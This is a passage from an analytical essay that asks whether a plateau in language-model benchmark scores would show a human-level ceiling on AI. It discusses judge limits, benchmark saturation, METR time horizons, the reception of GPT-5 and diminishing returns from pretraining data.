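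Even if a model wrote much better than people, the gap would be hard to measure. Suppose a fifth of readers choose between any two stories purely by personal taste and split evenly. Even the best story can then win at most 90 per cent of comparisons, which is an Elo lead of 382 points. If story C beats B 90 per cent of the time and B beats A 90 per cent of the time, the Elo formula predicts that C will beat A 98.8 per cent of the time, but C will still win only 90 per cent. Ratings in Go can climb by thousands of points because the rules determine who wins each game.

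Judges may also miss what is best in a text. The Times quiz gave a sentence from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, "As well ask men what they think of stone", as an example of clunky human writing. A reader replied in *hot take problems with ai prose* that it was perhaps the strongest sentence in the quiz. Commentators made a similar mistake about AlphaGo's move 37, and the rest of the game showed within hours that they were wrong. In literature, only later readers can correct such a mistake, and some of them will have learned their taste from the books they are judging. A fair test of superhuman prose would need whole novels, blind readers who know the best human work well, and a second reading some years later. No one has yet run such a test, even without the second reading.

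## What a plateau in language models shows

Readers who cannot tell a good story from a better one will rate the two equally, so measured quality can stop rising while models keep improving. This complicates premise 3, which predicts that the measured quality of language models will plateau near human level, and premise 5, which interprets such a plateau as the end of one scale rather than a limit on AI in general. A plateau has at least four possible causes, and what it shows depends on which of them produced it.

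### Four causes of a flat curve

A plateau may appear because the model already answers most of the test's questions correctly. A score cannot pass 100 per cent, and its growth slows well before that point. If every new version of a model tripled the odds of a right answer to any question, six versions might score as follows on two tests of the same subject.

| Version | Easier test | Harder test |
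|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 10% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 25% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the easier test would report a plateau from about version 4, while someone who saw only the harder one would report accelerating progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say AI is "hitting the wall", we would need a scale on which each extra point always means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI ability provides one. It is still fairly simple to recognise a test that has become too easy, because scores are near the maximum and models that tied on it get different scores on harder questions.

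Another possibility is that the judge can no longer tell the new model from the old one. Blind comparisons of the two then come out near 50–50, but a better judge can still separate them. A tenant might like two models' explanations of a lease equally well, while a lawyer sees that one of them missed a clause. Real outcomes can also reveal a difference that no reader noticed. If experts with plenty of time find no difference, and outcomes don't differ either, the judge probably isn't causing the plateau.

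Progress may level off because the training target is human-level. If training rewards only agreement with people, a model gets no extra reward for surpassing them, so its plateau should depend on whom it learned from. Two identical networks, one trained on club players' chess games and the other on grandmasters', should level off at different strengths. Changing the target should also restart the improvement, as it did when AlphaGo's developers trained a copy of their imitation network to win.

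Finally, the method may have stopped improving, with more text or computing power adding less and less. Scores then stay flat for every developer who uses the method, even on fresh questions with good judges and objective scoring. Such a plateau isn't particularly tied to human ability. Go programs stayed around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo, although the goal of winning doesn't limit a program to human level and much stronger play was possible. A plateau near human level is therefore weak evidence for a human ceiling, and a plateau well below human level is evidence against one.

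### The reception of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people thought the plateau had arrived. Altman had compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *GPT-5*, he judged the model barely better than Grok 4, which a competitor had released the month before, and reported that it still had trouble following the rules of chess.

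Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* is more positive about the model's ability, describing GPT-5 as clearly superior to OpenAI's earlier models at coding, creative writing and other tasks. But it also reports the largest user backlash in the company's history. Users were angry partly because OpenAI immediately cut off access to GPT-4o, which some had become attached to. The reception therefore reflected people's expectations and loyalties as well as the model's quality.

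At a dinner with reporters a week after the launch, Altman said that models had "already saturated the chat use case". He added that they were not going to get much better and might get worse, according to a CNBC article reposted as Newsio's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025). Crouse (2025), in *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6*, took this as an acknowledgement that chatbots may have plateaued. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* asked whether language models as a whole might be a plateau technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* interpreted Altman's remarks more narrowly, as a contrast between chat and the agents OpenAI was betting on, which carry out long, complex tasks but are not necessarily better at small talk.

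The narrower interpretation fits his words better, and it also fits what users can learn from a chat. If GPT-4o already wrote a good birthday message, a user asking for one had no way to notice that GPT-5 was better at debugging software. For everyday conversation, the most likely explanations are therefore that users had run out of questions that one model would answer better than the other, or that they could not tell which answer was better.

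Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thought the problem was the method of training larger models on more text. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he credited this method with the great improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4. He argued that developers kept scaling up after GPT-4 but got diminishing returns, so they turned to further training of the models they already had. He compared this to tuning a car instead of building a more powerful one, and argued that it would bring better scores on particular benchmarks and incrementally better products, but no more large leaps. In an interview carried by NSPR (2025), a public radio station, he said that making models bigger to make them much smarter had "stopped working across the board".

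Marcus also blamed the method, but for a different reason. He thinks neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data, and he cited a new study from Arizona State University in which step-by-step reasoning failed on such cases. He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and models of the world. He therefore accepts something like premise 5, since he thinks another kind of AI could succeed where language models stall. But his evidence does not support a ceiling at human level. Children learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, so a model that breaks those rules has stalled below human level, if it has stalled at all.

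At least one curve was still rising that month. The nonprofit METR pays skilled professionals to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve to each model's results that predicts the chance of success from the time $t$ a person needs. The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

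where $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's results for the leading models of the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, Grok 4 had 1 hour 50 minutes and GPT-5 had 2 hours 17 minutes.

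That is a modest improvement of 25 per cent on the previous best model, and Marcus could fairly call it incremental. It was also only a month's progress. People were comparing GPT-5 with their memory of GPT-4, released more than two years earlier, but the models in between had already delivered much of the improvement they expected.

### Scores since August 2025

No general plateau followed. The best score on Tier 4, a very hard set of problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that the best agent succeeded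 on 2.5 per cent of them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR's time horizons grew from about an hour to as much as 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
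| METR time horizon, 50% success | about 1 hour (March 2025) | up to 27 hours, on newer tasks (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

There are also signs of faster progress. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research and estimated that the company's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

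Two of the measures in the table illustrate how a test can have too few unsolved questions left to measure further progress. Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated, since even a vastly better model could gain only 2.4 points. Scores on this tier will therefore show a plateau in 2027 whether or not the models have improved.

METR had the same trouble with its older tasks. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) described an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks. Without them, the curve would have become meaningless once models passed the upper end of the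 older tasks' range.

Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that if two specialists each attempted 50 new 32-hour tasks, the work would take 3,200 hours in total and probably cost more than a million dollars. Some future plateaus may simply reflect a lack of money for new tests.

The growth in time horizons is easier to trust than the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then really be 12 or 62 hours. Improvements at different points on the scale are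 also hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a success rate of 50 per cent is too low a bar and points out that the tests have plenty of room left if we demand 80 or 95 per cent. On METR's curve, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which gives $b = 0.81$. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, the horizon is less than 4 minutes at 95 per cent and about half a minute at 99 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, but it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar upward trend. If they do, a higher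 bar makes the horizons shorter but doesn't show a plateau.

The Remote Labor Index reports the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a professional's. A system that just matched the professional every time would score 100 per cent, and so would one whose work every client greatly preferred. The index therefore measures how often a system reaches professional level, but not how far above that level it is. If scores flatten near 100 per cent, they will fit premise 3's prediction even if the systems keep improving. Evaluators could avoid this problem by comparing the newest systems with one another, or by measuring what the finished work achieved, such as the sales from an online shop.

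### Shortage of text and diminishing returns

Newport's diagnosis of pretraining has held up well. In November 2026 OpenAI published its base models' losses on a fixed set of text not used in their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these figures and found that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Most of the gains between them must have come from later training and longer reasoning.

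Those gains were large in some fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of ability since 2023. On three of them, models trained to reason before answering made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. So the loss curve was nearly flat during years when measured ability was improving faster. Newport was right that pretraining had slowed, but wrong to expect only incremental improvements from the training that followed.

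A shortage of human text is one reason to expect diminishing returns. In the Chinchilla law, the formula that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of text it reads, part of the gap above the loss floor depends only on the text:

$$L - E \ge \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Even an infinitely large model trained on $D$ tokens cannot get below this bound. The original fitted values are $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$, so a model pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, as the largest K2-Horizon model was, stays at least 0.084 nats above the floor. Halving that bound takes about 12 times as much text, or 180 trillion tokens, and halving it again takes more than 2,000 trillion. Developers can add private archives, repeat the text they have or generate synthetic text, but the amount people write does not grow 12-fold every few years.

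This limit would stop a model before it could imitate people perfectly. Defenders of the ceiling argument therefore cannot take a flat loss curve as a sign that a model has learned all it can from people, because the model may only have run out of text.

Diminishing returns can be temporary. Cotra and Denain find that since February 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. OpenAI attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in computing power. A method that seems exhausted may start improving again when somebody finds a better way to use it, so several years without progress don't prove that it has reached a limit.

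The acceleration is uncertain, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. A shift towards more code in the training data would reduce that loss without making the models better at predicting prose. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so we cannot tell from the curve how much improvement remains.

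If language models stalled for lack of text, premise 5 would be largely right. A shortage of human writing does not restrict a program that generates its own games, as AlphaGo Zero did. EDUCAUSE Review describes language models as one branch of AI, which may be a plateau in the field's longer progress. A commenter on Newport's post pointed out that human brains prove that much more capable systems are possible. That doesn't show that anyone will build such systems soon.

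EDUCAUSE Review also cites electricity demand as a reason language models may be near their limits. A plateau caused by an electricity shortage would count against premise 5, because the same shortage would slow self-play. A plateau caused by exhausted tests would support neither premise, because it would show nothing about the models' ability. If judges had become the obstacle, the plateau would matter for every AI that learns from human ratings, not only language models.

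### What would count against a ceiling

The ceiling argument risks becoming impossible to refute. If models stall, a defender can say they have reached the human level. If models surpass that level, the defender can say reinforcement learning made them something other than imitators. To avoid this, we need to decide in advance what the argument predicts.

A fair test of pure imitation would train a base model only on the work of people whose ability we know, in a field where a rule decides the score. The model would write at temperature 1, and no stronger machine would have contributed to the training text. If the model beat the best of those people in their own specialities by a wide margin, the proof that a perfect imitator scores only the average would still be valid, but it would be a poor guide to real models. The chess experiments came close to this test, and at temperature 1 their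 models did not surpass the best players they had learned from.

The argument predicts that the scores of language models, as companies build them, will improve more slowly around human level, even on tests where much higher scores are possible. The slowdown should come at different points for different abilities, depending on how good people are at each. A score that passed the best human performance without slowing would count against the prediction, and this has already happened in mathematics, where models have solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Premise 3 is therefore false as a forecast about all language models, although it may still be true of base models, the only ones Cotton-Barratt's version covered.

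OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a connection between loss and ability that would be harder to reconcile with the argument. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques use intelligence that a model gained by learning to predict a very large body of data. According to Free Press Journal, he said that when OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to produce groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics. If he is right, closer prediction of mostly human text contributed to results that no human had reached. But these models had also learned from rewards, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two contributions.

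Continued progress doesn't rule out a ceiling higher up, because an S-shaped curve that will eventually level off looks like exponential growth at first. METR has seen no slowdown in its time horizons, and explains that if it fitted an S-shaped curve to them anyway, small differences in the data would lead to very different predictions of the final level. Forecasts of a plateau at human level face the same difficulty, so they have to rest on an argument about what would cause the plateau.

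### Progress on checkable tasks

These scores also don't show that models have improved at everything. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best where a program can check the answer, so the tasks on which models improve fastest are also the easiest to measure. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had little early data for it.

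METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff finding no design useful, unless models can meet the bar without producing useful designs.

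Real work is also messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded at 46 per cent of the company's researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate ranged by type of work from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from OpenAI's data that, after an adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, the company's agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark would suggest tasks 33 times as long.

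Part of that gap comes from how METR defines a task's length. Its two-hour tasks take two hours for somebody new to the project, and an experienced employee might finish them much sooner. Another part probably comes from the scoring. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised to maintain, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of running such tests.

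These results show that models perform worse on real work, but OpenAI's agents still doubled their success rate in seven months. The results don't show how fast models are improving at tasks such as choosing a research question, where success may take years to recognise. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Either a stall or rapid progress in that kind of work could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.
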